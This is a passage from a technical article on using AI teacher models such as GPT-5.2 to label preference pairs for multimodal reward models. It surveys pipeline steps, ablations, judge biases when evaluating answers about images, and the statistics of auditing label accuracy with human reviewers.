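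A much smaller change would be enough. The short answer leads by 5 points on accuracy and trails by 5 on completeness, so each 0.01 of weight moved between the two narrows the overall gap by 0.1, and moving 0.08 produces a tie. The prompt sets no minimum weight for accuracy, even for a question that asks for a number.

Developers who save the individual scores can check for this without running the teacher again. They can recalculate every label with different weights and see which labels change. They could also set fixed weights for each type of question, or never label an answer as preferred if it gets the requested fact wrong.

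### Repairing sets that are all good or all bad

Sometimes the answers to a question all score high or all score low. Such sets yield few useful pairs, and Zhang and colleagues want a mix of clear and close comparisons. When every answer scores low, a randomly chosen commercial model writes a better one using the reference. When every answer scores high, the pipeline adds noise to the image and has the original model answer again, which should produce a worse answer.

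The repair for weak sets partly undoes the protection against style differences, because the new answer is usually the chosen one and usually comes from a different model than the rejected answers. Picking the commercial model at random prevents any one style from always winning, but the student may still learn to prefer commercial models' prose. A wrong reference also does more harm in this repair, because the model writing the better answer can copy the reference's error. The repair for strong sets keeps the same model, so the style should change less.

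### Scoring each answer alone

In listwise scoring, an answer's position in the prompt can affect its score. Telling the teacher to ignore the order may not remove this position bias, so GPT-5.2 also does pointwise scoring, in which it scores each answer on its own in a separate request. The pipeline keeps a pair only if both rounds score the same answer higher. This cut the dataset by about 17 per cent, from 405,000 pairs to 337,000.

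If GPT-5.2 gave more weight to accuracy in the listwise round and to completeness in the pointwise round, the two rounds would rank the bicycle answers differently and the pipeline would drop the pair. But scoring each answer separately introduces a new source of error, because GPT-5.2 can weight the criteria differently for each answer. In the example, the short answer scores 8.4 when accuracy gets the larger weight and 7.4 when completeness does, while the fuller answer scores 7.6 and 8.6. If the weights differ between the answers, the fuller one wins either way, by 8.6 to 8.4 when accuracy gets the larger weight only for the short answer, and by 7.6 to 7.4 when it gets the larger weight only for the fuller one.

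A simple calculation shows how much an agreement rule could help. If each round orders a pair correctly with probability a, and the rounds make their mistakes independently, the share of correct labels among the pairs that remain is

a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

If each round is correct with probability a and the errors are independent, the rounds disagree on a share 2a(1 − a) of the pairs. A loss of 17 per cent of the pairs would put a at about 0.91, and about 99 per cent of the remaining labels would be correct. The true share of correct labels is almost certainly lower, because the same model scores both rounds with the same reference and criteria. If GPT-5.2 consistently misreads an axis, both rounds will agree on the wrong answer.

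The rule also sets no minimum gap between the scores. An answer that wins by 0.01 in both rounds becomes the chosen one, and neither the reward-model loss nor the DPO loss depends on the size of the gap.

### How much each step helped

Zhang and colleagues tested the later steps with an ablation, which compares versions of a system with and without particular parts. They trained a reward model on the pairs from listwise scoring alone, then added the repairs and finally the pointwise scoring. The accuracy figures combine 6,128 comparisons from three benchmarks.

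| Steps included | Pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Listwise scoring | 355,000 | 76.1% |
| With repaired sets | 405,000 | 76.9% |
| With pointwise scoring and the agreement rule | 337,000 | 78.7% |

The repairs also added 50,000 pairs, but the extra data probably explains little of the gain. Training on random samples of the finished dataset gave 78.5 per cent with 83,000 pairs and 78.9 per cent with 317,000. Training on 50,000 fully filtered pairs gave 77.5 per cent, more than training on the 405,000 pairs that existed before the agreement rule was applied. The 0.8-point gain from the repairs amounts to only about 49 of the 6,128 comparisons, and repeating the training might give a different result.

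The agreement rule has stronger support, because it raised accuracy while removing data. Zhang and colleagues credit it with reducing position bias and removing unreliable pairs. A second listwise round with the answers in a different order might have helped just as much, but they did not test this.

They also compared their pairs with equal numbers from four other datasets. People labelled MM-RLHF, GPT-4V rated the answers in VLFeedback, and open models judged the answers in RLAIF-V piece by piece. Most of the labels in MMPR, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, come from checking final answers.

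| Other dataset | Pairs used | Accuracy with that dataset | Accuracy with GPT-5.2's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 50,000 | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 73.2% | 78.5% |
| VLFeedback | 317,000 | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| MMPR | 337,000 | 65.9% | 78.7% |

These comparisons hold the number of pairs constant, but the questions, the models that wrote the answers and the source of the labels all differ. For example, Zhang and colleagues used a much newer teacher than VLFeedback did, and answers from much newer models. Wang and colleagues designed MMPR to train answering models, not reward models, and list no safety questions among its sources. The GPT-5.2 pairs include safety questions, as does Multimodal RewardBench, which supplies 77 per cent of the test comparisons.

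The result also depends on the benchmark. On the one from the MM-RLHF project, MM-RLHF's human labels gave 94.7 per cent accuracy and GPT-5.2's labels gave 77.1, though that benchmark has just 170 comparisons. Weighting the three benchmarks equally reduces GPT-5.2's lead over MM-RLHF from 6.3 points to 3.1.

### The untested parts: references and structured reasoning

Zhang and colleagues did not test the reference or the structured reasoning separately. Even the simplest version in their ablation used both, so its 76.1 per cent includes any effect they had. To separate their effects, GPT-5.2 would need to label the same answers with and without the reference, and with and without the structured reasoning.

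Text-only studies give some indication of what to expect. Shi and colleagues found that judges averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy when they explained their reasoning before the verdict and 72.3 per cent when they did not. Judges that first wrote their own answer and criteria, as GPT-5.2 does in part, reached 74.6 per cent, while judges with a guided reference reached 79.1 per cent.

Those judges were ordinary chat models following a prompt. Models trained to reason before they answer can gain much more. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, a text-only set of answer pairs, with reasoning switched on or off. Averaged over the test's four parts, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.1 per cent with reasoning off. Adding a list of criteria raised this to 84.0, adding a reference raised it to 85.3, and switching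 on reasoning raised it to 89.7. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50 per cent on the difficult chat and safety questions even with reasoning on.

Safety was also an exception for the larger model, which scored 95.3 per cent on that part of the test with written criteria and 87.7 per cent with reasoning. The safety criteria described what a proper refusal looks like, which a model cannot work out by reasoning longer about the answers. GPT-5.2's fixed steps may have a similar role because they specify which qualities to count, though a capable reasoning model may not need them to find a wrong number. Jayarao and colleagues report results with criteria and references only for models with reasoning off, so their results do not show how much either would help a reasoning judge.

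### GPT-4o as author and judge

An earlier project, *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), relied almost entirely on one teacher, GPT-4o, to train an open model that scores answers about images and explains its scores. In about 73,000 of the 113,000 training examples, GPT-4o scored a single answer, following instructions from seven existing benchmarks. It also wrote a reference where the instructions needed one.

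The weakness is the one Krumdick and colleagues measured in text-only tests: a teacher's mistake can enter both the reference and the verdict.

The other 40,000 examples compare two answers. About 25,000 of these labels come from GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback, and about 15,000 from people who compared or corrected answers. To avoid unclear preferences, Xiong and colleagues selected 20,000 VLFeedback pairs whose average ratings differed by more than 0.6, then added 5,000 ties. GPT-4o was given each label and then wrote an explanation for it. A wrong label can therefore come with a convincing explanation, and the student learns from both.

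The main test of scoring measured how closely the trained model's scores followed GPT-4o's. The correlation was 0.73 for the 7-billion-parameter version, up from 0.36 before training. On a separate benchmark with human scores, the correlation was only 0.31. The figures are not directly comparable because the two tests use different questions, but a student that copies GPT-4o's mistakes would do well on the first test. The results were more reassuring for comparisons of two answers, where the 72-billion-parameter version agreed with human labels 73.6 per cent of the time when ties were left out, about the same as GPT-4o.

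Xiong and colleagues then used the trained judge to label pairs for DPO. For each question, it compared every pair among five answers in both orders, for 20 comparisons. Judging both orders cancels out a consistent preference for whichever answer comes first. The answer with the best total became the chosen answer, and the one with the worst total became the rejected answer.

One result raises doubts about how much GPT-4o's judgments added. On LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a test of visual conversation, a 7-billion-parameter student improved from 90.7 to 100.3 with the trained judge, and to 98.6 when it served as its own judge without any judge training.

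### Two teachers and a shared rubric

*Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used two teacher models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, to label the same pairs. Both followed a fixed rubric covering fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. Each teacher devised an ideal answer without an outside reference, gave both candidates overall scores from 0 to 10 and explained its verdict.

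The researchers discarded pairs on which the teachers chose different answers or gave very different scores. After further checks, they had 41,000 pairs of answers about images, video and audio. They lost between 10 and 29 per cent of the pairs, depending on the source. Two teachers are less likely to make the same error than one teacher scoring twice is to repeat its own, but both can still misread the same chart.

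People checked 300 of the remaining labels. The majority view of four annotators matched the label for 83 per cent of all the checked pairs and 82 per cent of those about images. Some of the mismatches may be ties, because annotators could call two answers equal. About half of the checked pairs were close comparisons, which make up 28 per cent of the dataset, so accuracy across the whole dataset may be somewhat higher. Even so, many of the labels that two teachers agreed on were doubtful.

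The method also has the style problem that Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid, because each pair has one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. In one set of image pairs, the answers came from Qwen2.5-VL 7B and the older LLaVA-1.5 7B. GPT-4o-mini preferred LLaVA's answer in 7 per cent of cases, and Doubao did so in 2 per cent. A student could match nearly all of these labels by recognising which model wrote the answer, without looking at the image.

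A 7-billion-parameter reward model that learned to write the rubric explanations averaged 71.8 per cent on tests with images, video and audio, compared with 64.4 per cent for a version trained without them. The explanations clearly helped the student as training material, but this comparison does not show that the rubric made the teachers' verdicts more accurate.

Kong and colleagues also compared their image data with an equal amount of LLaVA-Critic's. After supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on the reasoning part of VL-RewardBench was 60.5 per cent with their data and 58.3 per cent with LLaVA-Critic's. Reinforcement learning widened the gap, with scores of 68.0 and 58.8 per cent. However, the reward rules differed between the two datasets in that stage, and half of the LLaVA-Critic examples scored single answers, while the test compares pairs.

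### Labels from checking the final answer

Some labels don't require a teacher model to judge the responses. For most of MMPR, Wang and colleagues had InternVL2 models write several solutions to each question and end each with a clearly marked final answer. A program compared that answer with the reference. Solutions that matched could be used as the chosen response in a pair, and those that didn't match or had no clear final answer could be used as the rejected one. This produced about 2.5 million pairs.

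A program's result doesn't depend on how polished the prose is, and it is the same every time. But the program checks only the last line. A solution to the bicycle question could misread two bars, make a second mistake that cancels the first, and still be accepted because it ends with "March, 50". Training would then reward the faulty reasoning along with the answer.

Strict matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, such as a synonym or a full sentence where the reference has one word. Wang and colleagues therefore left general photo questions and document questions out of this part of the dataset. The program also cannot detect when the reference itself is wrong.

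For another 750,000 pairs, they had no clear answer to check, so they relied on the image instead. They took a model's answer, removed the second half and had an InternVL2 model complete it without seeing the image. They labelled the original answer as chosen and the new completion as rejected. For the bicycle chart, a model given only "Sales climbed from January to a peak of" would have to guess the number.

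This assumes that an answer written with the image is better than one finished without it. That is probably true on average, but in a particular pair the guess made without the image may be right, or the original answer may be wrong. In other pairs the difference is trivial. In one of the paper's examples, both answers place a woman in a public park and describe the surroundings in the same words up to the cut. After that they differ only in supporting details, so the student learns little from the label about where she is.

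Zhang and colleagues also made labels from human choices between images. They gave the student pairs of generated images that people had already compared, along with the text prompt used to generate them. If people preferred the first image, "Image 1 is better than Image 2" became the chosen answer and the opposite statement the rejected one. Adding 133,000 such pairs raised overall accuracy from 78.7 to 79.4 per cent. The two statements differ only in which image they favour, so they can teach a student to compare images but not to judge the quality of a written answer.

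### Labels from inserted errors

Another way to know which of two answers is worse is to add a mistake to a correct one. In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a question, a correct answer and the type of task, and had it introduce a relevant mistake while keeping the length and style. For example, it changed "There are four planes visible in the image" to "There are six planes visible in the image." GPT-4o did not see the image, so it could not misread it. When people checked 500 samples, 97 per cent met the researchers' criteria for such edits.

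The label can still be correct when the original answer has other flaws. If a description of the bicycle chart also gets the colour of the bars wrong, both versions contain that mistake, and the inserted error still makes the edited version worse. But an edit that accidentally fixes an error can reverse the label. This happens if the original answer wrongly gives "March, 60" and GPT-4o changes it to the correct "March, 50".

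The two answers differed in length by an average of 3 tokens, the word fragments that models process, compared with 15 to 27 in four other datasets. But the rejected answer was longer in 79 per cent of pairs, typically by about one token, so a student that always chose the shorter answer would match most of the labels. Zhang and colleagues object more broadly to inserting errors, because reward models can learn to recognise the traces of editing and then do poorly on naturally written answers.

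The method does not suit every task. Wadhawan and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions and those that require reading text in an image, which would probably exclude many questions about charts. Their 30,000 pairs also helped stronger students less. Across ten benchmarks, the average gain from DPO was 6.5 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 models, but only 1.5 per cent for the newer Qwen2.5-VL models. Artificial mistakes may be less useful to a model that makes few mistakes of that kind.

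In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.2 11B create its own training pairs. For descriptions and other long answers, the model altered details in its own writing. For questions with short answers, it answered each one 16 times. If the most common answer appeared at least five times, it became the chosen answer, and a different answer became the rejected one. The model then judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers trained it on its reasoning only where it had picked the intended answer both times. After four rounds, its accuracy on VL-RewardBench had risen from 38.3 to 53.8 per cent.

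The most common answer can be wrong, especially on questions that are hard for the model. If seven of 16 attempts read the March bar as 60 and five read it as 50, then 60 becomes the chosen answer even if the correct reading is 50. Yet Lin and colleagues got better results with the most common answer than with the datasets' correct ones. This was partly because the model's judgments matched more of the pairs, which left more examples for training. Cutting the data to the same size reduced the advantage but did not remove it.

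The researchers suggest that a correct label can also come from poor reasoning. In one example, the model picked the intended answer for its style and missed a transcription error in the other. Training on that explanation would teach the model to favour style, despite the correct label. The method also barely improved safety judgments, with accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench rising from 31.7 to 32.9 per cent. The researchers think this is because they never asked the model to write harmful answers for its training pairs.

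## Errors teachers make when judging images

When a teacher judges text, everything it needs to check is already in words. With an image, it must also perceive the relevant detail correctly and use that detail in its judgement. For example, when comparing two answers about a bar chart of bicycles, a teacher may choose the fuller but incorrect answer because it misread the bar for March, or it may read the bar correctly and choose that answer anyway. Both errors produce a wrong label, but more accurate perception would prevent only the first.

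### Misreading the image, or ignoring it

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the two failures separately. They use "perceptual judgment bias" to mean a judge's failure to mark down answers that contradict the image. They took correct answers and had a language model change only the details about the image in each one, such as a colour, count or position, while keeping the structure and style of reasoning. A judge then compared the correct answer with the altered one.

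The judge answered the visual question itself in a separate request. If it got both the comparison and the question wrong, the researchers attributed the error to misperception. If it answered the question correctly but failed to prefer the correct answer, they concluded that it had perceived the image but relied on the text of the response.

| Judge | All errors | Misperceived the image | Perceived it correctly but misjudged |
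|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B, retrained | 14.3% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

For all three judges, more than half of the errors came after the judge had answered the visual question correctly. The split is approximate because a judge can guess correctly, or give the right answer without having noticed the detail that changed. Either would make relying on the text look more common than it is. The researchers also count equal scores as errors, although a developer could discard tied pairs.

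Park and colleagues also made answers in which both the visual detail and the reasoning were wrong. Judges without the special training preferred the correct answer over these more than 80 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower when only the visual detail was wrong and the reasoning stayed plausible. A judge can detect bad reasoning without using the image, so a test full of badly argued answers will overstate how well a teacher checks images.

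The researchers retrained Flex-Judge on about 3,000 sets of three answers: a correct one, one with a false visual detail, and one with both a false visual detail and faulty reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for ranking them in that order. Its error rate fell from 23.5 to 14.3 per cent on the kind of edit it had trained on, but its agreement with human preferences, excluding ties, rose only from 62.3 to 64.5 per cent. In a separate comparison, that agreement reached 64.1 per cent after training on ordinary pairs from MMPR and 64.4 per cent after training on pairs with altered answers. Training on altered answers seems to have helped the judge catch one kind of error without making it much better overall.

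The judges in the table have only 7 billion parameters each, so a teacher like GPT-5.2 should make far fewer of these errors. The misperceptions should become rarer as vision improves. The other kind of error may not, since larger models are also prone to it.

### Preferring the more informative answer

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) removed the image from the judge's prompt and found that it made little difference (*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*). On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences on 66.5 per cent of pairs with the image and 65.5 per cent without it. On another, the figures were 61.1 and 57.9 per cent. None of the six judges in this test lost 5 percentage points or more on either benchmark.

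The researchers attribute this to informativeness bias, a preference for the answer that offers more explanation, facts or context. They had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3 per cent of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3 per cent of the time when they had preferred the less informative one, far below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Length explains only part of this 59-point gap, which was still 44.6 points among pairs of similar length. Using GPT-4o both to sort the pairs and to judge them may have widened its gap, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a gap of 40.6 points on the same benchmark.

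In one example, the question was about a park's name, which was not visible in the image. The judge chose an answer with an invented name over one that correctly said the name was not visible. When asked the question directly, the same model answered that the name could not be determined. Park and colleagues found this failure in small judges, where a model perceives the image correctly but doesn't apply what it perceived.

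### M-JudgeBench: long wrong answers and hidden visual errors

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced M-JudgeBench, a set of 3,712 answer pairs in ten categories. The questions come from seven existing benchmarks, which mostly cover mathematics and academic subjects, and four capable models supplied most of the answers. Some pairs test whether a judge can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, and others test whether an answer's length misleads it. In a third group, both final answers are correct but one solution contains a flawed step.

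The table shows accuracy in three of the categories, along with the overall score.

| Judge | Bare correct answer against long wrong solution | Short correct solution against long wrong one | Clean solution against one with a visual error | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.3% | 61.2% | 99.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 20.6% | 47.4% | 96.8% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 33.5% | 93.5% | 50.4% |
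| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 60.6% | 90.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.4% | 46.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |

Bare answers like "March, 50" give only a result, and the judges nearly always rejected them in favour of a detailed but wrong solution. However, Chen and colleagues drew these pairs from questions that none of their answer-writing models had solved. The judges probably could not solve many of these questions either, and a judge that can't solve one has some reason to trust the response that shows its work. Even so, the resulting labels would be wrong on the hardest questions.

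The results for visual errors look much better. Each pair contains a correct solution and a copy with an inserted misreading of the image but the same correct final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 nearly always preferred the original, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did little better than chance.

Ordinary labelling is probably harder than this, because Chen and colleagues chose fairly easy questions for these pairs and wrote their judging prompts to suit each type of task. A misreading followed by a correct final answer can also make a solution contradict itself, which a judge could notice from the text alone. For example, a solution might say that the March bar reaches 60 and then conclude "March, 50".

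M-JudgeBench also shows a drawback of having one model write all the answers to a question, as Zhang and colleagues do to keep writing style from giving away the better answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct short solution 87.2 per cent of the time when two different models had written the pair, but 73.6 per cent when one model had written both. Similar answers help keep the student from learning style as a shortcut, but they are harder for the teacher to tell apart. Reference answers, which these judges did not have, would probably narrow the difference.

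### MM-JudgeBias: does the score depend on the image?

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested whether 26 models, used as judges, change their scores as they should when what they see changes. Each model scores one answer at a time from 1 to 10, first with the original question and image and then with something changed. The 1,804 samples draw on 29 benchmarks.

Five of the nine tests remove the question or image, or replace one of them with something unrelated, and the score should fall. If y is the original score and ŷ the new one, the researchers measure sensitivity, which they call bias-deviation, as the average of

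max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

over samples whose original score was above 1. Suppose a judge gives "March, 50" a 9 with the bicycle chart and a 5 with a black image. Its sensitivity is 4/8, or 0.5. A judge that still gave the answer a 9 would get 0, and one that dropped it to 1 would get 1.

The other four tests make changes that should not matter, such as a slight transformation of the image. Here the researchers measure stability, or bias-conformity, as the average of

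1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

so a score that moves from 9 to 8 gives 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. The overall result is the average of all nine tests.

| Judge | Sensitivity to a black image | Sensitivity to an unrelated image | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.869 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.858 |
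| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.141 | 0.277 | 0.539 |

The average understates the differences between judges because nearly all of them did well on the stability tests. Even with its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.1 was about as insensitive to the image as the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zhang and colleagues used its immediate successor, GPT-5.2, as their teacher. GPT-5.2 may not have the same weakness, but general ability is a poor guide to how closely a teacher checks an image.

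Forcing judges to give a score might exaggerate the problem, since a judge without the right image may have no sensible number to give. Lee, Park and Im therefore repeated the tests on three judges, this time allowing them to abstain. GPT-5 mini abstained on 17 per cent of samples, and its average on the rest was 0.595, close to its original 0.612.

Structured reasoning helped somewhat. The prompt told the judge to break down the criteria, inspect the question, image and answer in turn, and then combine its findings. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini's average rose to 0.645, and the average for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 0.660 to 0.726. The average for LLaVA-Critic-7B, which Xiong and colleagues trained specifically as a judge, barely changed. GPT-5 mini improved almost as much with a simpler instruction to check all three inputs, so the fixed steps added little for that judge.

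### Newer judges

Most of these models are at least a year old. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested a newer one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in August 2026, alongside eight older judges. Each judge scored a correct piece of reasoning and a copy with one false visual claim, and succeeded if it gave the copy a clearly lower score. Averaged across four datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 87 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 65 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 63 per cent. VisualPRM-8B, a small model trained to score reasoning steps, reached 85 per cent. Two of the datasets have only 16 and 22 questions but count as much in the average as the larger ones, so small differences mean little.

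In a further test on chart questions, eight of the judges, not including Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose from several candidate answers. Some candidates had bar values that were off by 25 or 50 per cent, larger errors than reading 50 bicycles as 60. Llama 3.2 Vision picked a wrong candidate 71 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 11 per cent, although Claude had been among the worst at marking down a false claim about a chart. Khanbayov and Kurban caution that a judge that abstains can rank the correct answer first without detecting any error.

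The four commercial judges changed their verdict 77 per cent of the time when the image was replaced with a blank one, but only 57 per cent of the time when it was replaced with an image from another question. Frequent verdict changes in a blank-image test may therefore show only that the judge detected that the image was missing.

A labelling model can be using an image even if its verdict stays the same when the image is edited. On one dataset, Llama 3.2 Vision detected every false claim when given the original images. When the researchers edited the images to make the false claims true, its scores moved, but never past the cut-off for a new verdict. A developer who looked only at the results for the edited images would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored the images.

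*VisionQ* (2026) tested 21 judges, several of them from 2026, on a different task, in which they compared the outputs of computer vision methods on a stated criterion. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.6 per cent, GPT-5.3-codex 63.1 per cent, and GPT-5.5 about the same as GPT-5.3-codex. Close visual comparison is evidently still difficult for these models. The task has no persuasive written answers, so it does not test whether the judges would trust the text over what they see. Unlike Park and colleagues, neither study separated misperception from reliance on the text, so the share of errors due to each has not been measured for the newest teachers.

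### What a short reference answer can fix

A reference answer lets a judge do part of a visual task by comparing texts. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, the judge sees the question, the reference answer, a list of criteria and the candidate answer. By default it does not see the image or video, so it cannot substitute its own reading of them for the reference.

Giving the teacher a reference answer works well when a visual error changes the final answer. If the reference is "March, 50", the teacher can reject "March, 60" even if the teacher misread the bar or never looked at it. A reference would also help with many of the errors above. Park and colleagues' instructions for altering their training answers required every altered version to end in a different final answer, so a correct reference would contradict all of them. The teacher could also use a correct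 reference to identify the bare correct answers in M-JudgeBench. A wrong reference would mislead the teacher on the same pairs.

A short reference helps much less when the final answer is right but something else in the response is wrong. Suppose one response to the bicycle question says "March, 50, up from 35 in February", and another says "March, 50, up from 45 in February". Both match the reference, which contains no February figure, so the teacher has to read the February bar from the chart, with all the weaknesses described above. If the second response has richer prose, the teacher may prefer it.

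Visual errors can be common even in responses that reach the correct final answer. *Do You See Me* (2025) found them in 29.0 per cent of such responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Only 54.8 per cent of those responses had no errors of any kind. Newer models should do better, but longer answers offer more opportunities for mistakes. If a response makes ten visual claims and each has a 97 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent.

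Telling the teacher to mark down anything beyond the reference, as Shi and colleagues did in their text-only study, would not solve this, because it would penalise 35 and 45 alike.

These conclusions about short references are inferred, since none of the studies compared short and full trusted references on the same image pairs. The closest test comes from Zou and colleagues, whose judges wrote their own references. GPT-4o first answered the question, then compared both candidates with its answer. This raised accuracy from 26.3 to 31.8 per cent when people had preferred the less informative response. But accuracy fell from 85.3 to 80.7 per cent when they had preferred the more informative one, partly because the judge rejected correct details that its own answer had left out. Overall accuracy fell from 66.5 to 65.1 per cent.

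The researchers then had GPT-4o build a fuller reference from the two candidate responses by checking each against the image, correcting or removing unsupported claims, and merging the results. Every detail in either response now had a counterpart in the reference, and overall accuracy rose to 75.8 per cent. But when people had preferred the less informative response, GPT-4o agreed with them on only 45.3 per cent of pairs.

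A reference of this kind mainly helps a judge that can see a detail but does not use it. If GPT-4o misreads the February bar while checking the candidates, the reference will contain the same error. Consistent with this, the method added 9.3 points for GPT-4o but only 3.3 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose vision is much weaker. The method also takes an extra request to the model for each pair, which roughly doubled the measured judging time.

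For charts drawn by a program, developers could avoid that risk by giving the teacher the whole table of numbers as the reference. The teacher could then check any claim about the shop's monthly sales against the figures 20, 35, 50 and 40, though not a claim about the colour of the bars. Photographs rarely come with such a table, and if the reference for a photograph is one word, the teacher has to check almost everything in a long description by eye.

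## Measuring how accurate the labels are

Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model on 337,000 labels from GPT-5.2 and report no human audit of the labels. They support the labels indirectly, by showing that a student trained on them scores well on public benchmarks. In an audit, people judge a sample of the labelled pairs, and the developer counts how often their choice matches the label. The precision of the result depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the dataset size, so a few hundred pairs can be enough.

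### Auditing a sample by hand

The sample should come from the pairs that the student will train on, after any filtering. Developers can divide these pairs by task and difficulty, then draw at random from each group. A small gap between the teacher's scores is a rough sign of a difficult pair.

Auditors see the image, the question and the two answers, but not the teacher's verdict or explanation, or the names of the models that wrote the answers. An auditor who has just read a convincing argument for the fuller answer about the bicycles is more likely to miss the wrong number in that answer. The reference answer can also mislead auditors, as it could have misled the graders in Krumdick and colleagues' text-only study. To avoid this, auditors can record a verdict from the image before they look at the reference.

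Each pair needs several auditors, some seeing the answers in one order and some in the other. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 20 graduate students compare text answers to a sample of 50 questions. Two students judged each pair, one in each order. Their verdicts were inconsistent on 14.5 per cent of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 33.2 per cent when a single capable model had written all the answers. These figures combine ordinary disagreement between people with any effect of the order. Zhang and colleagues' pipeline mostly produces pairs in which one capable model wrote both answers, so an audit of its labels would need more people per pair.

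In the same study, people took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare an easy pair and 10.4 minutes to compare a hard one. At those rates, three auditors who each compared the same 400 pairs would need between 146 and 208 hours in total, although comparing two answers about a bar chart should take less time than comparing two long essays.

Auditors also need to be able to call a tie. Suppose they judge 430 pairs and call 30 of them ties, and their majority choice matches the teacher's label on 344 of the other 400. Agreement is 86 per cent if the developer leaves out the ties, 80 per cent if each tie counts as a mismatch, and 83.5 per cent if each counts as half a match. The number of ties is worth reporting because the agreement figure depends on how they are counted, and because the student will learn a preference on those pairs that the auditors could not find.

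### From agreement to accuracy

Leaving out the ties, 344 of 400 labels match. This share is the raw agreement, A. With n pairs, its 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14/400) = 0.034

so agreement is 86 per cent, give or take 3.4 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many pairs.

Raw agreement equals label accuracy only if the auditors are always right. Let a be the label accuracy and h the probability that the auditors' majority verdict is right. If the auditors and the teacher make their mistakes independently, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

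A = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h), which gives a = (A + h − 1)/(2h − 1)

If the auditors are right 95 per cent of the time, label accuracy is (0.86 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90, or 90 per cent. This is higher than the raw agreement of 86 per cent because some mismatches are the auditors' mistakes. The margin of error grows to 3.8 points.

The estimate of 90 per cent label accuracy assumes that the auditors' mistakes are independent of the teacher's. That is generous, because the same polished prose can mislead both a teacher and a tired auditor. Label accuracy would be only 81 per cent if all the auditors' mistakes fell on pairs that the teacher also got wrong, and 91 per cent if they all fell on pairs that the teacher got right, so the estimate is close to the best case.

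Developers can estimate h from how often the auditors agree with one another. If two auditors are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree on a fraction p² + (1 − p)² of pairs. Agreement of 76 per cent therefore implies that each auditor is right about 86 per cent of the time, and that a majority of three is right about 95 per cent of the time. Developers can also mix in pairs with a known answer, such as questions about charts that a program drew from a table.

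### Correcting for chance

Two people who chose at random would still agree on half of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, the measure behind many of the results above, subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (A − E)/(1 − E)

Here E is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the teacher and the auditors each return each verdict. If the answers are in random order, the teacher and the auditors should each choose the first answer about half the time. E is then 0.5, and agreement of 86 per cent gives a kappa of 0.72.

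The result changes if the developer records the verdicts by some feature of the answers, such as length. Suppose the 400 pairs divide like this:

| | Auditors chose the longer answer | Auditors chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chose the longer answer | 292 | 28 |
| Teacher chose the shorter answer | 28 | 52 |

Agreement is still 344 out of 400. But each side chose the longer answer 80 per cent of the time, so E is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is only 0.56. The table also shows a difference that can't be seen in the total: the teacher matched the auditors 91 per cent of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 65 per cent when they preferred the shorter one.

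A fairly high percentage agreement can therefore correspond to a modest kappa. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several media, compared a judge's verdicts on whether outputs were correct with human verdicts. They agreed 70.8 per cent of the time, but Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.41. Raw agreement was 66.5 per cent for images and 74.4 per cent for video.

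### Groups that an average can hide

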